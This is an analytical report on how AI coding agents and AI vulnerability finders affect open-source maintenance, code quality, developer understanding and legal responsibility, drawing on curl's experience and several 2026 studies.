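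By spring, junk reports had almost stopped, but accurate ones arrived in greater numbers and took longer to assess. By June there was more than one a day. Curl refused all vulnerability reports in July, and Stenberg (2026), in *What the bliss taught us*, called the break possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, held a similar pause from 17 September to 6 October. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, reports that no emergency arose during the pause, although September still set a record for published flaws.

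In October, curl received about ten reports a day for part of one week. In response, the team made all reports of low or medium severity public from 26 October. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, hoped outsiders would help assess reports and check fixes. He accepted that making reports public would give attackers slightly longer to use the flaws, and said the key maintainers were close to their limit.

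Curl had meanwhile joined OSS Scanner, Anthropic's service for projects willing to receive reports that no person has checked. On 5 November it received 45 claimed vulnerabilities in one email. The maintainers' verdicts appear in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (Stenberg, 2026):

| Verdict | Reports |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

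The models had found a real problem in 41 of the 45 cases, or 91%, but only 11% of the cases were security flaws by curl's standards, which the project had recently tightened. One report was completely wrong, and its patch would have created the vulnerability that the report described. A few of the other patches were almost exactly right, but more often a person had to work through a long report and write the fix. Even so, only 11 of the bugs were still open 13 days after the email arrived. An experienced team can clear such a batch quickly, though Stenberg questions whether problems this minor, which no user had run into, justify the effort.

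### Whether the backlog will shrink

The hopeful case is that old code contains a limited number of serious flaws. Each repair removes one, and developers can catch others by scanning new code before they release it. Formal proof can rule out some memory errors. Anthropic argues that defenders will end up with far more secure software, after a dangerous period in which discovery outpaces patching. Stenberg also expects the wave to slow eventually, and he notes in his October slides that new findings tend to be less serious.

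Those slides also predict that backlogs will grow first, because the number of open-source maintainers is not rising as fast as the number of reports. In an example they quote from the security company Contrast Security, an AI scan of one large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000, about 400 times as much as the scan, not including the cost of any fixes. Fixes also lead to more reports. Stenberg writes that as soon as curl announces a fix, researchers use AI to look for omissions in it and for similar mistakes elsewhere.

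Anthropic's figures show 21 reports and 3 patches a day, so unpatched reports are piling up. If only 11% of the reports were security flaws, as at curl, there would be just over two new flaws a day, and three patches could keep up. But the share elsewhere is probably higher, because curl is one of the most closely examined programs in the world, and some of the patches must have gone to minor bugs. The counts published so far therefore don't show how many of the unpatched reports are security flaws.

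Attacks are the most direct measure of danger, and so far they are rare. VulnCheck traced 442 published vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used two. Perhaps most are of little use to attackers, or maintainers fixed them in time. This is weak evidence about flaws that have not been published.

Four figures would do more to settle the matter:

- **Serious flaws still open after 90 days.** Maintainers should confirm the severity, so that ordinary bugs don't inflate the count.
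- **New serious flaws in repeat scans.** If a stronger model finds fewer in a project that has already fixed the earlier ones, the supply is running down. OSS Scanner rescans projects periodically, so Anthropic could publish this.
- **The share of users protected 30 days after a release.** Faster patching helps little if this stays low.
- **Attacks on flaws that someone had already reported.** A rise would mean that the delay in fixing and installing was harming users.

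## Does AI increase or reduce the total work of maintenance?

In 2025, open-source projects had to fix coding agents' changes somewhat more often than people's, and some projects that adopted agents began making many more changes. Whether this increases the total work depends on how much human time each fix takes, which the main studies did not measure. Agents' code does not seem to need rewriting sooner than people's. The clearer danger is that faults accumulate over a long series of changes if nobody repairs them along the way.

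### An account of repair work

The time a team spends repairing its own recent changes is roughly

`repair work = changes merged × share needing a fix × cost of each fix`

Work here means human time, including the time spent noticing and confirming a fault, explaining it to an agent, reviewing the patch and reworking it if necessary.

Suppose agents double the number of merged changes, and the share needing a fix rises by a factor of 1.6. The team then has 2 × 1.6 = 3.2 times as many fixes to make, so its total work on fixes shrinks only if each one takes less than 1/3.2, or 31%, of the time it used to. If a typical fix once took two hours to find and write and half an hour to review, it must now take less than about 47 minutes in total. If review still takes half an hour, that leaves about 17 minutes to find and write the fix.

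The limit is less strict if people keep writing as many changes as before and agents add an equal number. Only the agents' half then needs fixing more often, so the number of fixes rises to 2.6 times its earlier level, and the work per fix has to fall below 38% of what it was. The limit would be looser still if output grew more slowly. Chen and Stratton found that developers opened 23% more pull requests after their companies adopted agents. If merges grew by the same amount and agents wrote all of them, the limit would be 51%. But reviews at those companies also took longer, so part of the work per fix may have been rising.

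The formula leaves out faults already in the code, including the security flaws that AI is now finding in large numbers. It also leaves out all maintenance other than repair.

### Follow-up fixes

The figure of 1.6 comes from *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026), which followed merged pull requests in popular open-source projects for 30 days. For each one, the researchers looked for a later pull request that was labelled as a fix and changed at least one of the same files. Two pull requests can change the same file for unrelated reasons, so two people judged whether the later one fixed the earlier one in a sample of 50 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the rest. In a later check of 60 pairs that the model had called fixes, 54 were fixes.

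Over the same period, 3.68% of 2,012 agent changes needed a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human changes. Because projects differ in how readily they fix things, the researchers then limited the comparison to the 218 projects that had both agent and human changes. There, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, which for events this rare means a fix was about 1.62 times as likely.

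Only 169 changes in the comparison needed a fix, so the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.39. If merges doubled, total work on fixes would decrease only if the work per fix fell below 45% of its current level at the low end of that range, or below 21% at the high end.

The comparison matches projects and dates but not tasks, so agents may have received different kinds of work. Reviewers may also have checked the agents' work less closely. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests had no recorded human review, and closer review might have caught some of the faults before merging. The method misses fixes that came after 30 days or changed only other files, so the true shares are probably higher for both groups.

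The largest limitation is that the changes date from December 2024 to July 2025 and came from models far weaker than those of late 2026. Code from newer agents may need fewer fixes than code written by people, or developers may now trust the agents with harder work and see as many faults as before.

Agents opened 69.6% of the fixes to their own changes, people opened 27.4%, and other agents opened the rest. This should reduce the human work per fix, but not eliminate it. Copilot opened 95% of the fixes to its own changes, but a developer still assigns the issue and reviews the result. Someone may also have spent hours working out why the first change failed.

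One warning sign for maintainers is the number of commits an agent takes to complete a change. Within a project, an agent's change that took ten times as many commits had about six times the odds of needing a fix later.

### How long agents' code lasts

Other studies of the same period found that developers change code written by agents less often than code written by people. *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (Sawada, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) compared 508 files created by agents with 508 created by people in the same 100 projects. In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many changes as the people's files. The gap narrowed from the fourth month.

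*Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) tracked individual lines of code in 215 projects until the end of 2025. In the first two weeks after merging, projects changed or deleted agents' lines at about the same rate as people's. After 90 days, the rate for agents' lines was about 35% lower. Averaged over the whole period, it was 17% lower than for people's lines in the same project. These results give every pull request equal weight. If every line is given equal weight instead, a few enormous pull requests dominate the results, and the difference is no longer clear.

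| Study | What the researchers counted | Agents' code | People's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Merged pull requests that needed a fix within 30 days | 3.68% | 2.34% |
| Sawada and colleagues | Bug fixes, as a share of all later changes to a file | 11.7% | 16.8% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Lines changed or deleted by the end of 2025 | 28.0% | 34.5% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Bug fixes, as a share of the commits that changed those lines | 35.6% | 32.5% |

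Most of these results are compatible. The difference in the first row is 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged changes, and a fix may alter only a few lines. Developers also change code to add features, tidy it up or keep it compatible with the rest of the program. If they make these other changes more often to code written by people, that code will change more overall, even though agents' code needs more fixes.

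The second row is harder to reconcile with the first because Sawada and colleagues found fewer bug fixes in agents' files by absolute count as well, 181 against 284. This may be partly because they studied only newly created files, which have no old behaviour to break. They also had to leave out Codex, whose changes needed fixes most often in the first study.

Code can go unchanged for reasons other than its quality. Sawada and colleagues point out that developers may avoid code they find hard to understand, and that some of the files may hardly ever run. Developers also change test files less often, and in the line-by-line study these files contained 35.6% of the lines from Copilot, Codex and similar assistants, compared with 24.1% of people's lines.

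The result can even depend on the method. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), the same researchers ran 88 versions of their analysis. In nearly all of them, code from agents that work under a developer's supervision, mostly Copilot, lasted at least as long as people's code. Code from Devin, which works more independently, changed sooner than people's in 15 of 22 versions that compared code across projects, but in only three once the researchers accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together. Comparisons within projects showed no difference. These studies are good evidence that agents' code was not disposable, but weak evidence that it was better than people's.

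They also show that people do most of the later work. People made 83% of all changes to the agents' files in Sawada's sample, and most of the changes to agents' code in the 88-version study by every count it used. Agents therefore wrote most of the quick fixes to their own work, while people did most of the extending and adapting.

### Complexity after projects adopt agents

Tracking single lines of code can miss a gradual decline in the whole program. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) compared open-source projects before and after their first pull request from an agent, using similar projects without agents to estimate what would have happened without adoption. Most of the projects adopted agents between April and June 2025.

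An automatic checker counted warnings about suspicious code. It also scored cognitive complexity, an estimate of how hard the logic is to follow, which rises as programmers put conditions and loops inside one another. The table gives the average changes after adoption. An asterisk marks results too imprecise to show whether anything changed.

| Monthly measure | 401 projects with no earlier sign of AI tools | 167 projects that already used AI editors |
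|---|---|---|
| Commits | +36% | +4%* |
| Lines added | +77% | +1%* |
| Warnings | +18% | +17%* |
| Complexity | +35% | +35% |

The projects in the second group gained as much extra complexity as those in the first, but produced little or no extra output. If Lehman was right that complexity makes a program harder to extend, those projects will take more work to extend later, in return for very little gain now.

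In the second group, complexity was already higher than expected two months before agents were introduced, so something else may explain part of the rise. Warnings are also different from faults, and many never matter to users. The study did not measure how long later repairs took, so it does not show that each fix required more work.

### Regressions over long series of changes

*SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can keep a program working through months of development. Each of its 100 tasks gives agents an old version of a Python project to update until it passes the tests of a later version, on average 233 days and 71 commits newer. In each of up to 20 rounds, one agent studies the failing tests and writes a short list of requirements, and a second agent changes the code to meet them.

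Most of the 20 models completed fewer than a quarter of the tasks without causing a regression. Only two, both versions of Claude Opus, did so for more than half.

Even a low risk per change produces results like these. If each round has a chance `r` of causing a regression, the chance of getting through `n` rounds without one is

`(1 − r)ⁿ`

If each of 20 rounds carries a 7% risk, an agent has a 23% chance of getting through all of them cleanly. To raise that chance to 90%, it would have to keep the risk to about 0.5% per round. Real rounds are not equally risky, and strong models often finish early, but risk accumulates in the same way in a project that merges hundreds of agents' changes a month.

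The main score in *SWE-CI* rewards agents whose early work makes later work easier. If `aᵢ` is the progress towards the final version after round `i`, the score is a weighted average:

`score = (γa₁ + γ²a₂ + … + γᴺa_N) / (γ + γ² + … + γᴺ)`

With `γ` set to 1, every round counts equally, and a larger `γ` gives later rounds more weight. For example, an agent that scores 60% in both of two rounds and one that scores 40% and then 80% have the same average, but the second agent's score rises to 67% when `γ` is 2. When Chen and colleagues raised `γ`, models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and MiniMax fell in the rankings, while Kimi, GLM and Qwen models rose. Some models seem to make quick gains that hold up less well.

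The set-up probably exaggerates how often agents would cause regressions in practice, because the agent that changed the code was not allowed to run the tests. An ordinary coding agent could run them, then find and undo a mistake within the same round. The results date from March 2026. Each company's newer models outscored its older ones, with the largest gains among models released that year.

### Inherited failures and untidy code

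A later agent may struggle because the code it inherits is already broken or because the code works but is badly organised. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) separated these two causes in *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?* They took sequences of three real changes from 50 Python projects and gave agents each later task twice, once starting from the developers' code and once from the code the agent itself had produced in the earlier tasks.

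Agents solved 5.6 percentage points fewer tasks when they built on their own work. When the tests of every earlier task also had to pass, success fell from 33.6% to 19.6%. But nearly all the trouble came from code that was already failing earlier tests:

| Agent's own code at the start | Task pairs | Success from developers' code | Success from agent's own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails some earlier tests | 1,349 | 23.7% | 1.9% |
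| Passes all earlier tests | 647 | 54.3% | 56.6% |

When the agent's earlier work was sound, it was as good a starting point as the developers' code. This supports the automation view, because the style of agents' code might cause few problems for a team that catches failures early.

The results in the first row look worse than they would in ordinary practice. The tests were hidden, so an agent could not see that its earlier work had failed. In 28% of the cases with inherited failures, the agent had produced no usable change for the preceding task, which a real team would presumably notice. But the projects were small, with a median of about 1,700 lines, so poor organisation could do little harm.

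*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) warns that code can pass its tests and still become harder to extend. *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?* (Patel, Hou and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. The researchers removed the contents of selected functions from real projects and had an agent write them again. They kept only versions that passed the existing tests, then asked an agent to resolve a real issue in the same code.

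Across four models and four benchmarks, agents did worse on code written by agents than on the original human code in 12 of 16 comparisons. The largest drop was 13.1 percentage points, on a benchmark with long changes to professional code. Each model attempted each task only once, so some of the smaller differences may be chance.

Standard measures of complexity mostly failed to explain the drops. Differences in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors were better predictors. For example, an agent might rewrite `page_count` so that a page size of zero returns 0 pages instead of raising an error. If no test covers that case, the new function passes the tests, but a later repair that relies on the error will fail. The extra complexity that Agarwal and colleagues measured may therefore be a poor predictor of how much agents will struggle, although it may still make the code harder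 for people to read.

### Upgrades, migrations and old systems

By the old textbook estimate, fixing faults is only about a fifth of maintenance. About a quarter is adaptive work, such as moving a program to a new version of a library or programming language.

Some of this work suits agents well, including the large but simple updates that Gu and colleagues described. In a migration, an agent can also check the new version against the old one, because the two should usually give the same results.

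That oracle has a weakness, because the old program's faults count as correct behaviour. In Python 2, dividing whole numbers with `/` drops the remainder, while Python 3 keeps the fraction. Suppose the shop's original function used `total / size`. For 101 products at 25 to a page, it would return 4 in Python 2 and 4.04 in Python 3. Comparing the two versions would reveal the difference immediately, and an agent could remove it by changing `/` to `//`. The shop would then run on Python 3 but still lose its last page.

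An agent can also migrate too little of the code. Pan and colleagues describe a scheduling library that had to work under Python 3. The human developer redefined an outdated name, `xrange`, once for the whole file. Claude Code, running a DeepSeek model, changed only the uses inside the function that the task exercised. The agent later solved another task when it started from the developer's version, but failed when it started from its own.

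One case is weak evidence of how often this happens, and upgrades make up a small part of such tests. Only 24 of the 300 changes in Pan's benchmark concerned compatibility with other software, dependencies or the build process, compared with 90 bug fixes and 81 new features. *SWE-Chain* (2026) tests upgrades more directly by giving agents a series of them, from one release of a package to the next. A series is more realistic than a single upgrade because a shortcut taken for one release can make the next upgrade harder.

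If someone can still run an old system's original program with realistic inputs, an agent can make thousands of comparisons against it overnight. Otherwise, someone has to reconstruct what the program is supposed to do, possibly from the memories of people who have retired.

If AI made each upgrade quicker, teams would not necessarily spend fewer hours on upgrades overall. A team that would have put off five releases of a library might instead install each one as it appears. The team would then have more changes to review each year, but it might avoid a much larger migration later.

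### Replacing software instead of maintaining it

If an agent can write a new program in an afternoon, a team might stop repairing the old one. *Disposable Implementations* (2026) considers services that agents regenerate from scratch when requirements change. This could remove the structural damage left by years of patches and keep complexity from building up with each change.

Replacement saves work overall only if

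`writing + checking + moving data and users < upkeep of the old program − upkeep of the new one`

AI greatly reduces the work of writing a new version of a program, but may do much less to reduce the other work of replacing the old one. A new version can offer the same interface and pass the acceptance tests, yet respond more slowly, fail in different ways, be less secure or handle stored data differently. *Disposable Implementations* points out that if agents write both the program and its tests, it is unclear who decides whether the new version is an acceptable replacement.

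Users may depend on behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose a delivery company's software reads the shop's page count and fetches one extra page, because its programmer noticed years ago that the last product was missing. A new shop program with the correct count would cause that software to request a page that does not exist. The shop's developers would have no test for this, and might not know that the delivery company used the page count.

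Stored data causes similar trouble. The shop's database may hold ten years of orders, including some that the old program saved in an odd format because of a bug someone has since fixed. The old code may still contain a few strange-looking lines that read those orders correctly. An agent working only from the current requirements would have no reason to write those lines again.

A team can reduce these risks by keeping its requirements, tests, design decisions and operating notes, and a record of how the software behaves in use. But someone has to keep these records accurate, so part of the maintenance moves from the code to the description of what the code must do. An agent that starts without the original design idea can also repeat the old program's mistakes.

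Replacement makes most sense for software with few users and no stored data, such as a script that draws a weekly sales chart. If the new chart looks wrong, the person who asked for it can see that and try again. A petrol company could not replace its payment software so easily. Even if an agent wrote a new version in an afternoon, the company would have to show that it worked with every model of pump and every bank before switching off the old one.

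## Do developers keep the understanding that debugging needs?

In experiments lasting a few hours or days, developers tend to understand code less well when AI writes it than when they write it themselves. The evidence that whole teams are losing the knowledge they need to repair their systems is much weaker, because most of it is testimony. Hardly any experiments have measured how often people catch a wrong patch written by AI. These problems can occur separately. For example, a developer could learn nothing new from an agent's repair but still know the system well enough to review it, and a team could lose a lot of knowledge when people leave, even if nobody's skills decline.

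### Learning to debug

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the randomised experiment at Anthropic that Osmani cites. Its 52 participants used Python at least once a week, and more than half had been coding for seven years or longer. None had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. Each had up to 35 minutes to write two small programs with it, a timer and a function that fetched records and handled missing ones. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write both programs correctly on request. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

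Participants with AI scored 50% on average and those without it scored 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper reports a smaller gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The score gap was widest on debugging questions, which asked participants to find and diagnose errors. Shen and Tamkin had not planned that comparison, but a plausible reason for the result is that participants without AI ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

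The researchers also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
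| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

The 12 people who relied on the AI for code or debugging averaged 33%. The other 12 AI users averaged 69%, about the same as the group without AI, so the whole loss came from half of the AI users. But people chose how they used the AI. Those who asked good questions may have been better learners anyway, and those who used it for debugging may have done so because they were struggling. The 24% score, which is the most direct evidence that people learn less when AI fixes their bugs, comes from four people.

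Everyone took that quiz within minutes of finishing. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT*, Bergh and Vassar (2026) tested whether such a gap lasts. They gave 55 computer science students three short exercises in C, then tested what the students remembered about them, both immediately and two days later. Students with ChatGPT did better on the exercises than students with only a web search (89% against 69%), but remembered less, scoring 41% against 53% on the first test and 39% against 52% on the second. The gap lasted but did not clearly grow. Bergh and Vassar also cite an earlier study of beginners learning Python, in which AI help made no clear difference to retention, even a week later.

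Good work done with AI can also hide a lack of skill. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave people logic puzzles and then took the AI away. Those who had asked it for help did worse afterwards, and their earlier scores overstated what they could do alone. A manager who judges a junior developer by AI-assisted repairs could likewise overestimate the developer's skill.

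The longest record comes from Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests. Yao (*When the Scaffold Stays On*, 2026) followed 10,419 of its users from 2018 to 2025. The site does not record who used AI, so Yao inferred it from signs such as fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick debugging retries. Yao argues that AI can either replace practice or add to it, and that the output can be identical in both cases even when people's skills are very different.

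### Knowing one's own code

A developer can be an excellent Java programmer without knowing how a particular shopping site stores its orders. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured this knowledge of a specific program. In the study, 35 students, academics and professional developers each wrote two short pieces of Java, one alone and one with a chat assistant. The researchers then planted four faults in each piece, for example by changing a plus to a minus, and asked the person who had written it to find them by reading the code. Participants also looked for five faults in a third piece that they had never seen.

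| | Wrote it alone | Wrote it with AI | Had never seen it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80.0% | 66.9% |
| Average length of search | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Correct lines marked as faults, as a share of all marks | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

Participants who had used AI performed more like authors of the code than like strangers to it. They spent only 30 seconds longer searching than authors did, after saving about ten minutes of writing time, but they missed one fault in five, compared with about one in nine for authors. Ten of them admitted to checking the AI's code only superficially, and one described the process as "tests pass, zap, done". Memory explains part of the difference in missed faults, since participants said they had simply remembered the original line for 59% of the faults they found in their own code and 34% in the AI-assisted code.

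A coding agent leaves programmers with less to do than a chat assistant does. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a small browser game. Some had an agent that edited their files, and the others had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines. The agent's users built more accurate games in less time but did much worse on questions about their own code. Everyone then had to add features using only the chatbot. The agent's users did no better at this, although they started with better code. The researchers' analysis suggests that these students' poorer understanding cancelled out that advantage.

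However, Oertel and colleagues summarise two smaller studies, with 15 and 21 participants, in which AI made no clear difference to comprehension. All these experiments used small programs and lasted a single session or a few days, so they are weak evidence about a system that a team has maintained for years.

### What teams know about their systems

*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI-assisted code is harder for other people to extend. In late 2024, 76 participants added a feature to a Java web application, 39 of them with AI assistants. Another 75 developers were then randomly assigned the resulting code to extend without AI. They took a median of 136 minutes with AI-assisted code and 173 minutes with code written without AI. Times varied so much that the data are consistent with AI-assisted code taking anywhere from 90 minutes less to 38 minutes more to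 extend. The quality of the finished code did not clearly differ either.

That is mildly reassuring about the code, but it doesn't show what happens to a team's knowledge. The second group was new to the code no matter how it had been written, so the experiment couldn't show whether the people who wrote it had failed to learn something. The participants were also adding features, not diagnosing faults, and none of the AI users handed the whole task to an agent.

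*Is This Code Mine?* (2026) surveyed 33 students whose agents had written both the specification and the code for their projects. The typical student had read 30% of the code before accepting it. Most did not know where each feature was in the code, and 55% could not modify it without the agent. Even so, 52% felt responsible for its defects. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite research in which developers felt less ownership of code as agents worked more independently. Feeling ownership of code is different from understanding it, but a developer who lacks both is unlikely to be able to explain an outage.

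The evidence on professional teams is mainly reports from practitioners. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) reviewed 76 practitioner sources and found many accounts of teams losing shared knowledge. The review can't show how common this is, because people who write about a problem are not a representative sample. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), one developer says that when nobody on their team understands the code, they give the bug to the AI, ask for a fix and run the regression tests. This keeps the software working as long as the AI can find the fault and the tests can detect a bad fix.

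### Catching a wrong patch

Someone reviewing an agent's patch to unfamiliar code is in much the same position as the participants who missed a third of the faults planted in code they had never seen. Reviewers might miss more, because the participants knew there were faults to find, while a reviewer may assume that a patch is right because it passed the tests. But reviewers might also miss fewer, because they can usually run the code, which the participants could not do.

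Research on automatic repair has paid little attention to reviewers. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, cite a survey of 260 papers up to 2018, of which under 7% included a study of people. In their own experiment, they showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security flaws, with two AI-written patches for each. Both patches passed the relevant tests, and participants chose the one they thought better. They favoured patches that made clear how the flaw had been fixed, kept the program's existing behaviour and looked easy to install. The researchers then told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two. Some switched to the supposedly human patch, although most ignored the claim.

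The experiment measured which patch people preferred, not whether they would reject a bad one, so it doesn't show whether clear explanations made participants better judges or only more willing to accept a patch. An explanation can be true even when the patch is wrong. An agent could correctly explain why the shop's last page was missing and still submit `total // size + 1`, which is wrong for 100 products. A reviewer who checked only the explanation might approve the patch, so the function's results for 99, 100 and 101 products would be more useful.

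Researchers could test whether explanations help reviewers judge patches by giving them a mix of right and wrong patches, with explanations attached to a random half. If explanations help, reviewers will approve more of the right patches and fewer of the wrong ones when the patches are explained. If explanations produce unearned trust, reviewers will approve more of both.

Some poor review has more to do with time than ability. Half of the developers surveyed in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) agreed that they sometimes approved agents' code they did not fully understand, because rewriting it would take too long.

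### The comparison with compilers and libraries

A common reply is that programmers have always depended on code they don't understand. Few read the machine code that a compiler produces, or the source code of the libraries they use. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, accepts that incomplete understanding is old, but says the gap can now grow faster and is harder to notice.

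A compiler is a poor comparison for an agent because a compiler follows a fixed specification. A programming language defines what each line means, so a programmer who understands the line doesn't need to read the machine code. An agent repairing `page_count` has no such definition of what an empty shop should show, so it has to guess. The team also has to edit the agent's output later, whereas programmers change a compiled program by editing the original code and compiling it again.

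Libraries are a closer match, since developers rely on them even though their documentation is often incomplete. But thousands of programs may use the same library, and usually somebody maintains it. If the petrol pumps had used a popular date library, a leap-day fault would probably have shown up somewhere else first. When an agent writes a date routine for one company, only that company's customers can expose its mistakes.

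The reply works best where people can check the results without reading the code. Two short conditions define a correct page count, so a team could use an agent's `page_count` like a library function, without ever reading its code. For code without such a simple check, like the invoice tax rules, the team still needs someone who knows what the code is supposed to do.

### Asking the AI to explain the code

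A team might also manage without remembering its code by asking an agent to explain it whenever something breaks. For small faults, this already seems to work better than memory. Participants in the Java experiment found 88.5% of the faults in code they had written that day, while the models that Daxerer and colleagues tested found over 96% of single planted faults in short Python programs. The two tests differed in several ways, but a team hardly needs to remember its code to find small faults, such as a plus sign that should be a minus.

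It is less clear whether explanations restore a person's understanding. In the Trio experiment, the five people who asked for explanations of the AI's code did well on the quiz. But in the study by Balepur and colleagues, the six agent users who asked for an explanation scored 64% on questions about their code, no better than those who pasted the task's wording into the prompt. Asking about one puzzling line may take more thought than asking for an explanation of the whole project, but these groups are too small to show it.

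An agent can also explain code only from the information it can find. Astro's agent kept changing the same condition until the maintainers wrote down why it was there, which they could do only because they still knew the reason.

Developers' knowledge of a system matters most when the agent fails, which fits Bainbridge's account of plant operators. If an agent misidentifies the cause of an outage, as even the best models sometimes did in the tests on large systems, its explanation will probably support the wrong cause. An engineer who knows the system may notice that the explanation doesn't fit, while one who doesn't can ask again or try another model but has little basis for choosing between the answers.

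### What a study lasting years would need to show

The longer studies so far have measured developers' activity and opinions, which don't show what the developers understood. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2026) examined two years of records from 800 developers' editors and found that AI users wrote much more code and also deleted much more. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed 95 engineers twice, six months apart, and found a modest shift towards checking work. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study outside the classroom has traced which practices prevent the loss of understanding.

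A better study would start before teams handed most repairs to agents, and would test developers' understanding of their systems directly. Every few months, researchers could plant faults in a copy of each team's system and measure how long developers take to find the causes, with and without an agent. Some of the faults should be ones the agent has failed to diagnose, because people will have to handle those. Equally experienced developers from outside the team should try the same faults. If the team's lead over the outsiders shrank, the team would be losing knowledge of its system. If both groups became slower without AI, the more likely explanation would be a general decline in debugging skill.

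Few teams would agree to give up AI for years, as METR's recruitment trouble suggests. Researchers could instead let every team use agents but require a random half to write down a suspected cause of each bug before seeing the agent's diagnosis. They would also need to record who left, since teams lose knowledge when people leave, even without AI.

To support the understanding view, studies would have to show both that developers forget their code and that outages last longer, or repairs fail more often, in the teams that forget the most. If a team forgot most of its code and its outages still became shorter, it had probably lost knowledge it no longer needed. But a few good years could not rule out a rare failure that nobody could repair.

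## Who is responsible when a machine's repair fails?

The company that releases the software is usually held responsible for a failed repair, whether a person or an agent wrote it. Coding tools' terms make the user responsible for their output, and the Linux kernel accepts AI-written patches only if a named person vouches for them. From 9 December 2026, European law will also require software makers to pay for some kinds of harm without proof that they were careless. However, the record of an approval rarely shows whether anyone checked the patch.

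### Explaining, putting right and paying

Being responsible for a change can mean having to explain it, fix it, or pay for any harm it causes. These duties often fall on different people.

Suppose a small company sells billing software to shops, and an agent repairs a fault that left tax off some invoices. The patch passes the tests and a developer approves it. But the new code applies last year's tax rate for some shops, and they undercharge for a month before an accountant notices.

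| Party | Explaining the change | Putting it right | Paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model maker | Knows the model but has probably never seen the patch | Can improve later models | Little, because its terms limit its liability |
| Tool vendor | May have a log of the agent's steps | Can change the tool's defaults and limits | Little, for the same reason |
| Developer who approved it | Has to say why it looked right | Writes or oversees the correction | Rarely, but may lose the job |
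| Billing company | Has to answer to the shops | Corrects the software | Whatever its contracts and the law require |
| Shops | Have to answer to their customers and the tax office | Reissue the invoices | Whatever they cannot recover |

In the open-source projects that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, agents opened most of the fixes to their own changes. But if an agent corrects a tax rate in the code, a month of invoices calculated with the wrong rate still has to be corrected. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also cite earlier research in which developers who fixed their own bugs said they did so mainly because they felt responsible for their code. A company can't count on that motive when an agent wrote the code, so it has to assign someone to watch for problems after the release.

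### The terms of coding tools

The tool vendor's terms of service will probably make it hard for the billing company to recover its losses from the vendor. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* (Treude, 2026) examined 14 policy documents from the providers of nine coding tools. These documents generally give users the rights to the code and responsibility for whether it is correct and lawful. OpenAI requires users to evaluate output for accuracy. Anthropic's consumer terms cap its total liability at $100 or the amount the customer paid, whichever is greater. Cursor and Replit require users to cover certain claims and losses arising from their use of the product.

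As an exception, OpenAI offers business customers some protection against claims over output, unless they disabled or ignored the relevant safety features. A large company may also be able to negotiate a better contract. Treude's main objection is that the terms treat whatever an agent does as its user's own act, no matter how many steps the agent took alone.

*Where Accountability Lives* (Farrag and Saber, 2026) compared such terms with the documentation for four coding agents. GitHub's Copilot agent cannot approve or merge its own pull requests, so a person has to. Cursor offers a product that can approve a pull request if the risk is below a threshold the customer sets, but Cursor's terms still make the user responsible for evaluating every suggestion.

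These don't strictly conflict, since a customer can delegate a check and still answer for the result. But it is hard to tell afterward whether the user evaluated anything, because the platform records the same kind of approval whether a person or Cursor's product made the judgement. Farrag and Saber found no mention in the four tools' documentation of a way to record that a user had carried out the check the terms require.

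The duties also vary between customers of the same company. GitHub's terms for individual users require them to review, test and validate output before using it. The three documents for volume-licence customers that Farrag and Saber searched contain no such duty, although the general law may impose one.

### Missing reviews

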